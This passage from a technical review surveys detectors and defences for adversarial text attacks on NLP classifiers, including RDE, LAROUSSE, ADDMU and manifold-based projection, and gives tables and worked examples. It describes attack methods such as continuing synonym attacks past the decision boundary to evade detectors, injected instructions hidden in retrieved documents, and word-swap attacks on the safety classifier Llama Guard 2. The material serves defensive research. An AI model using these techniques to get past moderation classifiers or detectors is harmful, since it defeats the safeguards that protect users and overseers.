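Studies from 2025 and 2026 qualify the pattern for larger models and other kinds of alteration. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (*At the Edge of Understanding*, 2026) trained a small eight-layer version of GPT-2 on children's stories without typos and then added random typos. They measured how unusual a text was with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds each representation from a few learned directions. Unusual texts need more directions or are rebuilt with a larger error. This score had an AUROC of 0.815 when 20% of the words contained a typo and 0.999 at 80%, compared with 0.762 and 0.982 for Mahalanobis distance.

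At the 80% typo level, all eight layers largely agreed on which texts were abnormal, so heavily misspelled text behaves like text from another source and stands out from the earliest of these layers. But agreement is easy when nearly every text is an obvious case, and Suresh and colleagues did not compare the layers at 20%. Their typos were also random rather than chosen to fool a classifier. They examined only layer 19 in Llama 3.1 8B, where clean and misspelled texts overlapped more, probably because the model had seen many typos in training.

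Injected instructions are also detectable in early layers. In *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025) studied prompts in which an attacker had hidden a second task inside a retrieved document. At the first layer of Mistral 7B, linear classifiers distinguished these from clean prompts with 87% to 99.5% accuracy. But the attacker had added foreign text instead of rewording the existing text, and the classifiers were trained on both clean and injected prompts, which is easier than detecting anomalies after training on normal text alone.

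The closest match to Chiang and Lee's attacks comes from work on toxic-comment classifiers. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) used gradients to replace words, then switched off the model's attention heads (the units that pass information between words) one at a time to find which ones the attack relied on. The most important head was in layer 9 of 12 in BERT and layer 6 of 12 in RoBERTa, but in layer 1 of 32 in Llama Guard 2, a model with 8 billion parameters. Switching off that head restored the correct label for 37% of the adversarial texts.

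Furniturewala and Zubiaga suggest that the weak point moves towards the input as models grow. Their evidence for a trend is thin, because they compare only three models, BERT and RoBERTa are about the same size, and Llama Guard 2 also has a different design. Each model initially gives every adversarial text the wrong one of two labels, so any change that flips its answers will seem to help. Accuracy on normal texts would show whether the change really helps, but they list this as still to be measured for Llama Guard 2. Their method finds where an attack takes effect, which may not be where the text looks unusual.

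The layers that respond most to typos also vary by model family. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) finds many typo-responsive neurons in the middle layers of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, but also many in the early layers of Gemma 2 and the late layers of the other two. A detector that relies on a particular layer would therefore need retuning for each model. None of these experiments compares normal text, text from another source and synonym-attacked text in a large model, so the evidence that adversarial text looks normal until the last layers comes from classifiers the size of BERT.

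## Density scores, and adversarial examples far from the decision boundary

Liu and colleagues' version of the off-manifold premise is about the class the victim model assigns to a text, so a test of it should measure how well the text fits that class. Yoo and colleagues do this with robust density estimation (RDE), which estimates how probable a text's last-layer representation is among training texts with the predicted label. RDE separates adversarial from normal texts very well on the standard attacks. Yin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ADDMU*, argue that this success depends largely on a shortcut. The standard attacks stop as soon as the label changes, so a detector may only be recognising that a text is close to the decision boundary.

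### A shared set of attacked texts

Yoo and colleagues ran TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and TF-adj against four types of classifier (BERT, RoBERTa and two older designs) on IMDB, SST-2, AG-News and Yelp restaurant reviews. They published the altered texts so that others would not have to repeat the attacks. TF-adj, for example, can take 44 hours to process 5,000 IMDB reviews.

The benchmark can draw normal and attacked texts from separate samples, which allows equal numbers of each. It can also draw both from one sample, so that adversarial texts appear alongside their originals and the ratio depends on how often the attack succeeds. Against BERT on IMDB, TF-adj succeeds only 11% of the time, which leaves about nine normal reviews for every adversarial one. RDE's AUROC is 0.99 in both setups, but its F1 drops from 95.0% with equal numbers to 73.7% when both kinds of text come from one sample. The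 figures below come from separate samples.

### Robust density estimation

A Gaussian distribution fitted directly to BERT's 768-dimensional vectors is unreliable. The training texts' vectors hardly vary in some directions, where the variance is around 10⁻¹². The squared Mahalanobis distance divides each squared deviation by the variance in that direction, so a deviation of 0.001 in one of these directions would add a million to a total that should average 768 for a normal text. A few outlying training texts can also distort the estimated mean and covariance. RDE deals with both problems before it computes a density.

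1. Run 8,000 training texts through the victim model and take each text's last-layer vector *z*.
2. Reduce each vector to 100 numbers with kernel principal component analysis. The ordinary version finds the straight directions in which the data vary most. The kernel version does the same after an implicit mapping in which the similarity of two vectors is exp(−γ‖z − z′‖²), so it can also follow curved patterns.
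3. For each class, look for the subset of its texts, slightly more than half of them, whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. This is the minimum covariance determinant method. The determinant grows with the volume that the texts occupy, so the search favours a compact core and leaves out the outliers. Take the mean μ and covariance Σ of that core.
4. For a new text, ask the victim model for a label, then compute the log-density of the text's 100 numbers under that label's Gaussian: −½[100 ln 2π + ln|Σ| + (z − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ)]. Flag the text if the result is below a threshold.

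A one-dimensional example shows the effect of step 3. The values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 40 have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 16.8, so a new value of 10 looks typical. If we keep only the four values with the smallest variance, the mean is 2.5 and the standard deviation is 1.3, so a value of 10 is almost six standard deviations from the mean.

Unlike Chiang and Lee's score, step 4 uses the predicted class, so RDE would flag review B from the two-dimensional example.

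The table gives AUROCs for a BERT victim. The plain Gaussian skips steps 2 and 3, and the next column adds only kernel PCA.

| Dataset and attack | GPT-2 perplexity | FGWS | Plain Gaussian | With kernel PCA | RDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, TextFooler | 0.769 | 0.871 | 0.945 | 0.968 | 0.977 |
| IMDB, PWWS | 0.717 | 0.908 | 0.924 | 0.946 | 0.952 |
| IMDB, BAE | 0.673 | 0.709 | 0.937 | 0.958 | 0.969 |
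| SST-2, TextFooler | 0.731 | 0.736 | 0.798 | 0.863 | 0.877 |
| SST-2, PWWS | 0.734 | 0.867 | 0.784 | 0.846 | 0.866 |
| SST-2, BAE | 0.670 | 0.603 | 0.768 | 0.806 | 0.810 |

RDE had the highest AUROC in 29 of 30 combinations across BERT and RoBERTa and all four datasets, without training on any adversarial examples. Most of the improvement over the plain Gaussian came from kernel PCA. The improvement varied widely between models. On Yelp reviews altered by TextFooler, RDE raised the AUROC from 0.665 to 0.964 for BERT, but only from 0.963 to 0.970 for RoBERTa.

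Adversarial examples are harder to detect in short texts. At a false positive rate of 10%, RDE catches 97% of the IMDB reviews altered by TextFooler, but only 66% of the SST-2 sentences altered by TextFooler and 48% of those altered by BAE.

In another experiment, Yoo and colleagues also counted failed attacks as adversarial, meaning texts that the attacker altered without changing the label. RDE's AUROC dropped sharply for BAE and TF-adj, which often fail. If replacing words were enough to push a text off the manifold, RDE should have detected many of these failed attacks too. The result suggests that RDE responds mainly to the change of label, although the failed attacks may also contain fewer changes. Yoo and colleagues note that some are nearly identical to the original texts.

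### Halfspace-mass depth

Colombo, Picot and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors*, replace the Gaussian with a score that assumes no particular shape for the data. Their detector, LAROUSSE, measures how deep a text lies inside its predicted class. The halfspace-mass depth of a point is

D(x) = average of P(H) over random half-spaces H that contain x,

where a half-space is everything on one side of a flat cut and P(H) is the share of the class's training texts on that side.

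To estimate the depth, LAROUSSE picks 10,000 random directions. It projects 32 random training texts of the class onto each direction, cuts at a random point in the middle half of their range, and records the share of texts on each side. Suppose 24 of the 32 texts fall to the left of a cut. A new text then scores 0.75 for that cut if it is on the left and 0.25 if it is on the right. Its depth is its average score over all the cuts. An outlier tends to have a lower depth because it falls on the emptier side more often than a text in the middle of the class does.

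The score depends only on which side of the cut an input falls, so it changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. Colombo and colleagues present this as protection against attackers who use gradients. It offers less protection against attacks like TextFooler, which never compute gradients.

They tested LAROUSSE on Yoo and colleagues' four attacks and five others, using three of the same datasets. The table gives averages over all nine attacks and three datasets. The false positive rates are measured when a detector catches 90% of the adversarial texts. Logits are the label scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities.

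| Input | Score | AUROC, BERT | False positives, BERT | AUROC, RoBERTa | False positives, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | Mahalanobis | 0.888 | 49.7% | 0.899 | 44.1% |
| Last layer | Halfspace-mass | 0.920 | 32.1% | 0.934 | 29.0% |
| Logits | Mahalanobis | 0.901 | 32.3% | 0.900 | 31.9% |
| Logits | Halfspace-mass | 0.919 | 35.8% | 0.928 | 32.1% |

On the last layer, the new score gives about a third fewer false alarms than the Mahalanobis detector. Colombo and colleagues describe that detector as Yoo and colleagues' method, but the formula they give uses ordinary means and covariances, without RDE's two refinements. The comparison is therefore with something like the plain Gaussian, which RDE had already improved on.

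Mahalanobis distance on the logits prevents nearly as many false alarms as LAROUSSE does. With two labels, the logits are two numbers, and their difference alone determines the classifier's confidence. If two numbers work almost as well as the whole last layer, much of the detectors' success may come from measuring how close a text is to the decision boundary.

Even at its best, LAROUSSE wrongly flags 29% of normal texts to catch 90% of attacks. Performance also varies between attacks. GPT-2's perplexity, the weakest score overall, beat the Mahalanobis detector on two of them. Colombo and colleagues suggest combining scores of different kinds, whereas MDRE combines the same kind of score from several models.

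### Continuing past the label change

Yin and colleagues compared the adversarial texts that RDE caught with those it missed. The victim model's two most probable labels tended to have similar probabilities for the texts RDE caught, but the gap was often wide for those it missed. To test how much RDE depends on the gap being small, they created far-boundary examples by continuing the attack after the label had changed, until the victim model gave the wrong label a probability of at least 0.9 (0.7 for SNLI, a sentence-pair task).

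In one example, the victim model labels with full confidence a comment that says the Steelers, an American football team, "still rock". An ordinary attack changes "rock" to "trembles" and stops when the model has 57% confidence in a wrong label. The longer search also changes "still" to "again", which raises that confidence to 95%.

Such examples are only slightly harder for an attacker to produce. For TextFooler on SST-2, the average number of queries to the victim model rises from 95 to 108, and the success rate falls from 95.1% to 94.8%. Human ratings of how well the changes preserve meaning fall from 3.96 to 3.90 out of 5.

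The table compares three detectors on ordinary and far-boundary adversarial examples, with BERT as the victim model. ADDMU is Yin and colleagues' own detector. The F1 scores are for a false positive rate of 10%.

| Dataset and attack | Detector | F1, ordinary | F1, far-boundary | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, far-boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, TextFooler | Confidence | 73.6% | 44.2% | 0.880 | 0.819 |
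| SST-2, TextFooler | RDE | 72.8% | 45.0% | 0.865 | 0.815 |
| SST-2, TextFooler | ADDMU | 75.8% | 72.2% | 0.888 | 0.880 |
| SST-2, BAE | Confidence | 58.3% | 21.1% | 0.790 | 0.704 |
| SST-2, BAE | RDE | 57.3% | 30.2% | 0.793 | 0.725 |
| SST-2, BAE | ADDMU | 58.9% | 64.1% | 0.823 | 0.846 |
| Yelp, TextFooler | Confidence | 80.4% | 75.0% | 0.906 | 0.871 |
| Yelp, TextFooler | RDE | 79.2% | 44.6% | 0.896 | 0.827 |
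| Yelp, TextFooler | ADDMU | 83.5% | 79.7% | 0.916 | 0.897 |
| Yelp, BAE | Confidence | 76.7% | 77.2% | 0.895 | 0.883 |
| Yelp, BAE | RDE | 74.5% | 75.4% | 0.891 | 0.881 |
| Yelp, BAE | ADDMU | 79.5% | 81.9% | 0.901 | 0.906 |

On SST-2, RDE does about as well as plain confidence on ordinary attacks, but its F1 drops a lot when the attack continues. On Yelp, continuing the attack lowers RDE's F1 even more than confidence's for TextFooler, but doesn't lower it for BAE. The shortcut exists, but its importance varies with the attack and the dataset.

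Yoo and colleagues had already run a similar test on IMDB with the same confidence threshold of 0.9, and RDE's AUROC fell by between 0.028 and 0.057. Yin and colleagues write that the problem is more severe than this earlier work suggested, but much of the apparent difference comes from the metric. In AUROC, their own results for TextFooler are similar, with falls of 0.050 on SST-2 and 0.069 on Yelp.

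An invented example shows how the two metrics can diverge. Suppose a classifier's confidence is 0.99 on eight out of ten normal texts and 0.6 on the other two. Its confidence is 0.57 on ordinary adversarial texts, so a detector that flags low confidence catches all of them. Its confidence is 0.91 on far-boundary texts. To catch those, the detector would also have to flag the 20% of normal texts at 0.6, so it catches none of them if its false positive rate is limited to 10%. But it still ranks each far-boundary text as more suspicious than eight out of ten normal texts, so its AUROC on these texts is 0.8.

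This example also shows a weakness in the far-boundary test. Yin and colleagues chose their thresholds so that adversarial and normal texts would have about the same average confidence, but their distributions can still differ. In the example, both averages are about 0.91, yet confidence has an AUROC of 0.8. In the real test on SST-2 with TextFooler, confidence had an AUROC of 0.819, when matching distributions would have given about 0.5. Far-boundary examples weaken the shortcut without removing it, so RDE's remaining AUROC of 0.815 on that test isn't good evidence that it detects anything else.

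Perplexity's AUROC moved in the opposite direction. For TextFooler on SST-2, it rose from 0.724 on ordinary examples to 0.806 on far-boundary ones, and Yoo and colleagues had also seen it rise on IMDB. The longer search replaces more words, which makes the text odder as language but makes its representation fit the wrong class better. The text therefore becomes more out-of-distribution in one of the term's three senses and less so in another.

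As a partial remedy, Yoo and colleagues briefly fine-tuned the victim model to be as unsure as possible about 80 adversarial texts they had already caught. This recovered roughly a quarter to two-thirds of the lost AUROC. By design, the fine-tuning moves adversarial texts closer to the decision boundary, so it partly restores the shortcut.

### Was it worse than random guessing?

Yin and colleagues state that RDE does worse than random guessing on far-boundary examples, taking 50% as the F1 of a random guess. That is the F1 of a detector that flags half of all texts at random. Their detectors may flag only 10% of the normal texts, and a random detector with that limit would also catch only 10% of the adversarial ones. By this reference's own arithmetic, its precision on equal numbers of texts would be 50% and its F1

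2 × 0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.167, or about 17%.

RDE weakened considerably but stayed well above chance. Its F1 of 45.0% on SST-2 with TextFooler corresponds to catching 31.9% of the adversarial texts, about three times as many as random guessing would catch. Its lowest F1 in any test with BERT or RoBERTa is 30.2%.

It did fall to chance level with a BiLSTM, an older kind of network, where its F1 was 15.6% for ordinary TextFooler attacks on SST-2. On far-boundary examples, its F1 rose to 24.0%, which nearness to the boundary doesn't explain.

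Yin and colleagues did not test MDRE, but their far-boundary results for a related detector, DIST, are also relevant to it. DIST compares a text's average distance to 600 neighbours in the predicted class with its distance to neighbours in the closest other class. On SST-2 with TextFooler, the share of adversarial texts it caught fell from 64.0% to 20.7% when the attack continued past the boundary. Yin and colleagues also report that LID detects attacks on text poorly, although Liu and colleagues had some success after training a regression on examples of each attack. MDRE might do better than DIST because it uses four models and learns from adversarial examples, but its published results come from attacks that stop once the label changes.

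### ADDMU's two uncertainties

ADDMU starts from the same premise as the density detectors. Yin and colleagues assume that adversarial examples lie off the manifold of the training data, and that a model is usually uncertain about such inputs even when it gives one label a high probability. They measure this uncertainty in two ways.

ADDMU measures model uncertainty by running the unchanged text through the network ten times, with dropout switching off a random 20% of the units each time, and computing the variance of the outputs. Feinman and colleagues' image detector uses nearly the same measure.

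For data uncertainty, ADDMU leaves the network alone and varies the text. It makes 100 copies and replaces random tokens with a mask symbol, hiding 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of them, with 25 copies at each rate. If *y* is the label the model gave to the unmasked text, then

DU(x) = average of (1 − p(y)) over the masked copies.

Suppose the model labels a text negative with a probability of 0.95. If it gives "negative" probabilities of 0.9, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.4 on four masked copies of the text, the data uncertainty is 0.4. For an ordinary negative review whose masked copies get 0.98, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.90, the data uncertainty is 0.05.

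The two numbers have different scales, so ADDMU converts each into a p-value, the share of unaltered training texts with at least as high an uncertainty. If 100 out of 1,000 training texts have at least as much dropout variance as the new text, the p-value is 0.1. Fisher's method then combines the two p-values, q₁ and q₂. If they are independent and the text is normal, −2(ln q₁ + ln q₂) follows a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom. The combined p-value therefore has a simple form:

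q = q₁q₂(1 − ln(q₁q₂)).

Two p-values of 0.1 combine to 0.056, and so do 0.02 and 0.5, so two moderately unusual results can be as suspicious as one very unusual result and one ordinary one. The two uncertainties probably aren't independent, which would make the combined p-value inaccurate as a probability. But it doesn't need to be accurate, because ADDMU uses it only to rank texts and sets the threshold from the permitted false positive rate.

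Combining the two scores helps moderately. On far-boundary TextFooler examples from SST-2, model uncertainty alone had an AUROC of 0.854, data uncertainty 0.845, and the combination 0.873 (0.880 in the main results). Across all the tests with BERT, the combination was best in 70 of 96 comparisons. But if one score is weak, the combination can do worse than the stronger score alone. On SNLI pairs with far-boundary misspellings, data uncertainty detected only 13.9% of adversarial texts, model uncertainty 60.7%, and the combination 44.9%. Fisher's method weights both scores equally, whereas MDRE's logistic regression could learn to give the weaker one little or no weight.

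The comparison with RDE is somewhat biased towards ADDMU, because Yin and colleagues tuned ADDMU's settings on about 100 attacked texts per dataset but ran RDE with the settings from its original paper. ADDMU also needs over a hundred passes through the network per text on most datasets.

Averaging RDE's density over masked copies of each text helped it detect TextFooler examples far from the decision boundary. The share it caught rose from 31.5% to 61.5% on Yelp, but only from 31.9% to 36.6% on SST-2, so masking can also help a density score, but not reliably.

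### Fragile, but not necessarily off the manifold

ADDMU's success doesn't confirm its premise, because neither uncertainty measures distance from the training data. A simpler explanation for data uncertainty's success is that an attacker makes the label depend on a few replacement words, and masking one of them may restore the original label. If the wrong label depends on two words, at least one is masked in 19% of copies at the lowest masking rate and 64% at the highest, or about 43% on average. Masking would work just as well if the altered text lay in the middle of the wrong class.

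*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) also separates confidence from stability, using attacks that make an image classifier more confident than it is on normal images. Plain confidence then does worse than chance as a detector, which never happened with the far-boundary texts. A score based on whether the classifier's decision stays the same under small alterations beat confidence in all 42 runs at every attack strength. But Mahalanobis distance beat this score on the strongest attacks, with an AUROC of 0.88 against 0.73, so distance can still detect a confident mistake on images.

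Text detectors have continued to rely on adversarial examples being near the decision boundary. Gao, Dou and colleagues (*On the Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Efficient Data-free Adversarial Detection*, 2023) add one fixed vector to every input's representation and flag the text if its label changes. They explain that this works because adversarial texts lie closer to the boundary. On AG-News with TextFooler, their detector was 95.8% accurate, compared with 85.0% for RDE, but they report no test on examples far from the boundary. Zhu and colleagues (2026) also base their detector partly on the idea that attacks often push a text just beyond the boundary.

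### When the label really has changed

ADDMU still misses more than half of BAE's ordinary SST-2 examples. Yin and colleagues suspected that some of these were not adversarial, because the attack had changed the sentiment and the classifier's new label was correct. One BAE attack turned "a bright sheen" into "a bad sheen". BAE is prone to this because it chooses replacements with a masked language model, and a word's opposite often fits the sentence as well as its synonym. Hauser and colleagues found that using the top 48 or 50 suggestions of such a model doesn't preserve meaning unless the attack also requires each replacement to be similar to the original word.

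To check, Yin and colleagues asked crowdworkers to label altered texts as positive or negative, with three workers for each task. The table shows how often the workers chose the opposite of the original label. The last column, calculated for this reference, estimates the share of adversarial texts ADDMU would catch if we removed those whose sentiment had changed, assuming the relabelled texts are representative.

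| Dataset and attack | Caught by ADDMU | Sentiment changed, among caught | Sentiment changed, among missed | Caught after removing changed texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, TextFooler | 67.1% | 12.9% | 36.0% | about 74% |
| SST-2, BAE | 45.9% | 13.6% | 59.7% | about 65% |
| Yelp, TextFooler | 78.7% | 21.1% | 41.1% | about 83% |
| Yelp, BAE | 72.5% | 22.9% | 42.5% | about 78% |

Of the BAE examples on SST-2 that ADDMU missed, 59.7% had changed sentiment, compared with 13.6% of those it caught. Removing the examples that changed sentiment would reduce the gap between the two attacks from 21 percentage points to about 9, but ADDMU would still miss roughly a third of the remaining BAE examples.

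A larger study supports the finding that BAE often changes the label. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked 378 people to judge film and restaurant reviews that nine attacks had altered. The participants gave the original label to 88.8% of unaltered texts, 85.9% of TextFooler's and only 55.4% of BAE's. Since they mislabelled 11.2% of the unaltered texts, much of the 13.6% disagreement with the original labels among the examples ADDMU caught may be ordinary human error. Yin and colleagues don't report how often their own workers mislabelled unaltered texts.

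Yin and colleagues conclude that detectors miss examples with a changed label because these examples probably lie close to the training data of their new class. This could reconcile the off-manifold premise with the finding that some "adversarial examples" look normal. If those examples are normal texts with correct labels, they are not counterexamples, and excluding them is legitimate because an adversarial example is meant to keep its correct label.

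It could also make the premise impossible to refute, if its defenders dismissed every missed example as one whose label had changed. The relabelling avoids this because it relies on human workers, who could have found changed labels equally often among caught and missed examples but didn't. About 40% of the missed BAE examples on SST-2 kept their sentiment, so they are genuine adversarial examples that ADDMU failed to detect, and the premise still has to explain them.

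But we can't tell from the study where any of these texts lie. ADDMU measures uncertainty, so a missed text could be far off the manifold and still give a stable prediction. When an attack actually changes the sentiment, the classifier's new label is correct, so any detector of classification errors should flag fewer of these texts, whether or not errors lie off the manifold. The results are therefore as consistent with ADDMU detecting ordinary mistakes as they are with the premise.

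A direct test would compute a density score such as RDE's separately for altered texts that kept their label and those that did not. If the premise holds, the texts that kept their label should lie far from the assigned class and the others close to it. If the texts that kept their label were just as close, the premise would fail for those attacks.

The same check would be useful for far-boundary examples, because the published relabelling covers only ordinary ones. A search for a text that the classifier labels negative with high confidence may well find one that really is negative. The ratings of preserved meaning hardly changed, but they don't rule this out, since a single word like "bad" can reverse a sentence's sentiment while leaving most of its meaning intact. Some of RDE's losses on far-boundary examples may therefore come from texts that it correctly treated as normal.

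## Measuring distance from a learned surface of ordinary text

RDE describes each class by a single bell-shaped cloud of representations. In *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Nguyen and Luu (2022) instead trained a network to imitate the representations of ordinary texts, and treated the points the network can produce as the data manifold. Textual Manifold-based Defense (TMD) moves the representation of each new text to a nearby point on this learned surface and then classifies that point. TMD tries to restore the correct label rather than flag the text, so it isn't a detector. But the length of the move is a distance from the manifold, and Nguyen and Luu used it to test the off-manifold premise directly.

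### Why one connected surface is not enough

The network is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two networks are trained against each other. A generator turns a random vector *z* into an artificial embedding, and a discriminator is trained to distinguish artificial embeddings from real ones. Since *z* has far fewer dimensions than an embedding, the generator's outputs form a low-dimensional surface.

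Earlier studies found that language model embeddings form separate clusters, so Nguyen and Luu assume that the manifold consists of several disconnected pieces. An ordinary GAN can't reproduce such a manifold because its random vectors come from a normal distribution, which covers a connected space, and its generator is a continuous function, which always maps a connected space to a connected set.

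Suppose the real data lie at −1 and 1, and the generator is G(z) = tanh(10z). Most outputs are close to −1 or 1, but about 12% lie between −0.9 and 0.9, where there are no data. With tanh(100z), the share is 1.2%. A steeper generator puts fewer outputs between the clusters but can't eliminate them. *Learning Disconnected Manifolds* (2020) proves an upper limit on how precisely such a GAN can match disconnected data. In *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), a GAN trained on separate line segments learned a connected shape that also covered the gaps.

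Errors in the gaps harm a defence most, because adversarial text can lie there. In the two-dimensional example from the first section, the adversarial review B lies between the positive and negative segments. If the generator's bridge ran through B, the defence would treat the review as being on the manifold, and projecting it would change neither its position nor its wrong label.

### A separate code for each piece

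Nguyen and Luu therefore use InfoGAN, a variant whose generator takes a second input, a discrete code *c*. The code has a fixed number of possible values, with none in between, so the generator can use each value for a separate piece of the surface.

The generator could also ignore the code. To prevent this, a third network, Q, looks at a generated embedding and estimates which code produced it, and training rewards the generator when Q succeeds. This maximises a lower bound on the mutual information between the code and the embedding, which measures how much the embedding reveals about the code:

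I(c; G(z, c)) ≥ H(c) + average of ln Q(c | G(z, c)),

where H(c) is the entropy of the code. With 50 equally probable codes, the entropy is ln 50, or 3.91. If Q always gives the true code a probability of 0.9, the bound is 3.91 − 0.11 = 3.80. If all the pieces overlap completely, Q can do no better than 1/50, and the bound is zero.

Nobody knows in advance how many clusters there are or how many texts each contains. Nguyen and Luu therefore learn the probability of each code from how often Q assigns real embeddings to it, so that the probability of an unnecessary code shrinks towards zero. For BERT on IMDB, one of *z* and *c* has 50 components and the other has 40, but the paper's main text and appendix are inconsistent about which is which. Either way, each piece has at most 50 dimensions in a space of 768.

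### Projecting a text onto the surface

Once the generator is trained, TMD processes a new text as follows.

1. Run the text through the language model and take its embedding *t*.
2. Use Q to find the most probable code for *t*, which selects one piece of the surface.
3. Draw *k* random vectors *z* and generate a candidate embedding from each, using the selected code.
4. Keep the candidate closest to *t* and call it t̂.
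5. Classify t̂ instead of *t*.

The distance from the surface is

d(t) = ‖t − t̂‖₂,

the ordinary straight-line distance between the embedding and its projection.

Review B is at (4, 0.7). Suppose Q selects the positive segment and the random candidates are (1, 1), (3.8, 1) and (7, 1). The closest to B is (3.8, 1), which the classifier correctly labels positive. The measured distance is 0.36, although the segment is only 0.3 away, because no candidate landed directly above B. Review C, which the attacker moved all the way to the negative segment, would keep its wrong label after projection.

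The formula doesn't use the label that the victim model predicts, so it tests whether adversarial texts are far from all ordinary texts. Liu and colleagues instead assume that adversarial texts are far from the class the model assigned them to.

Sampling also makes the measured distance depend on how common an embedding is. For example, on a one-dimensional surface where G(z) = z, with 100 random candidates, the nearest candidate is on average about 0.013 away from the point 0 but about 0.09 away from the point 2, by this reference's calculation. Both points are exactly on the surface, but random draws rarely land near 2. A large distance can therefore mean either that a text is off the surface or that it is in a sparsely populated part of it.

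### The test with random synonyms

Nguyen and Luu tested the premise that adversarial text lies off the manifold of ordinary text, using IMDB reviews and three classifiers based on BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. For each test review, they made an adversarial version with BERT-Attack and a control version by replacing random words with synonyms. The share of words replaced in each control matched the average for the adversarial reviews. They compared the distributions of distances from the manifold for the original, adversarial and control reviews.

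For all three classifiers, the adversarial reviews lay clearly farther from the surface than the originals, while the distribution of distances for the control reviews was nearly identical to that of the originals. The originals came from the test set, so memorisation by the generator doesn't explain why they were close to the surface. Nguyen and Luu plot the distributions but don't report an AUROC, so it is hard to say how well the distance would work as a detector.

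This is better evidence for the premise than most of the earlier experiments on text provide, because Liu and colleagues had no comparable control. It rules out the explanation that replacing a few words with synonyms is enough to push a review off the surface. But the adversarial and control reviews still differ in several ways:

- BERT-Attack picks the words that matter most to the classifier, while the control picks words at random.
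- BERT-Attack takes its replacements from a masked language model, which may suggest words that fit the sentence but aren't synonyms.
- Every successful attack changes the label, and most random swaps don't.
- BERT-Attack stops once the label changes, so many of its reviews probably end near the decision boundary.

The control may also be weaker than it looks. Nguyen and Luu limited the classifiers' input to 256 tokens of a review, but the average review has about 314 words. Unless they shortened the reviews before swapping words, about a fifth or more of the random swaps in an average review fell past that limit and couldn't affect the classifier. An attack that ranks words by their effect on the classifier wouldn't replace words there.

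A review taken from just before the attack's last replacement could serve as a stricter control, because it already contains words that BERT-Attack chose to mislead the classifier, but the classifier still labels it correctly. If the distance grew steadily with each replacement, the wording would probably be responsible. If it grew mostly as the classifier's confidence fell, it would mainly measure nearness to the decision boundary. Continuing the search after the label changes, as Yin and colleagues did, would show whether the distance shrinks again as the classifier becomes confident in the wrong label.

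### Which embeddings they measured

Nguyen and Luu write that the premise holds in the embedding space of pretrained language models. However, their appendix says they fine-tuned the models for ten rounds on each classification task and kept the fine-tuned models for the robustness tests. They take the embedding from the marker at the start of the text for BERT and RoBERTa, and from the last token for XLNet. The embeddings therefore almost certainly come from the fine-tuned classifiers, just before the output layer.

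Fine-tuning arranges these embeddings by label, so a large distance may only mean that a review is near the decision boundary, as with Chiang and Lee's last-layer score. Adversarial texts looked normal in the early layers that Chiang and Lee examined. Nguyen and Luu say they had no time to study the intermediate layers, so their test can't show whether adversarial texts leave the manifold in an earlier layer.

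*GeoDetect* (2026) reports that adversarial examples also lie off the manifold in models that embed images and text together. This does not show whether the same is true in the early layers of a text classifier.

### Accuracy under attack

To test TMD as a defence, Nguyen and Luu attacked 1,000 texts from each dataset. The attacker could replace up to 30% of the words in an AG-News story and 10% in an IMDB or Yelp review. The altered text had to keep a similarity of at least 0.84 to the original, measured with a separate sentence encoder. The table shows how often a BERT classifier still gave the correct label. The last column shows the best of three other defences. Two of them train the classifier on blends of synonyms, and the third combines the classifier's answers on randomly reworded copies of the text.

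| Dataset and attack | No defence | TMD | Best other defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News, PWWS | 39.2% | 70.0% | 39.3% |
| AG-News, TextFooler | 27.9% | 50.0% | 35.5% |
| AG-News, BERT-Attack | 39.0% | 55.2% | 52.3% |
| IMDB, PWWS | 6.5% | 38.7% | 41.4% |
| IMDB, TextFooler | 2.3% | 44.2% | 39.1% |
| IMDB, BERT-Attack | 1.0% | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Yelp, PWWS | 13.7% | 36.8% | 33.3% |
| Yelp, TextFooler | 10.5% | 40.9% | 31.2% |
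| Yelp, BERT-Attack | 2.8% | 28.6% | 43.8% |

TMD is best in seven of these nine rows, and in 23 of 27 when RoBERTa and XLNet are included. It hardly affects accuracy on ordinary texts, which changes from 94.39% to 94.29% for BERT on AG-News, but it roughly doubles the running time. TMD helps less with the large version of BERT on AG-News, where accuracy under TextFooler rises only from 20.8% to 30.5% and accuracy on ordinary texts falls by 1.8 points.

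The improvements are far too large to be chance, but they don't prove that the attacks had left the manifold. TextFooler and similar attacks choose which words to replace based on the classifier's probabilities. After projection, the classifier receives only points on the learned pieces, most of which probably lie well inside one class. Its probabilities may then barely change until the embedding is assigned to a different piece, which gives the attack little information to guide its search. Running TMD on adversarial texts already generated against the undefended classifier would separate this effect from that of moving text back to the manifold, because the search would be finished before TMD was applied.

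An attacker can also look for points on the surface that the classifier mislabels. Defense-GAN, TMD's forerunner for images, projects each image onto the surface learned by a GAN. Jalal and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, searched the generator's inputs for pairs that produce similar images but different labels, and reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy to 3%. Text attackers can't choose an embedding freely, but the result shows that a classifier can still mislabel a projected point.

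### When a closer match does not help

Nguyen and Luu also replaced InfoGAN with a GAN of the same basic design but without the discrete code, so that its surface was connected. The table compares the two on IMDB under BERT-Attack. The reconstruction loss measures how far embeddings are from their projections.

| Classifier | Loss, separate pieces | Loss, connected | Accuracy under attack, separate pieces | Accuracy under attack, connected |
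|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 3.12 | 3.71 | 33.7% | 4.3% |
| RoBERTa | 17.68 | 19.64 | 51.6% | 2.9% |
| XLNet | 4.68 | 7.06 | 19.2% | 4.0% |

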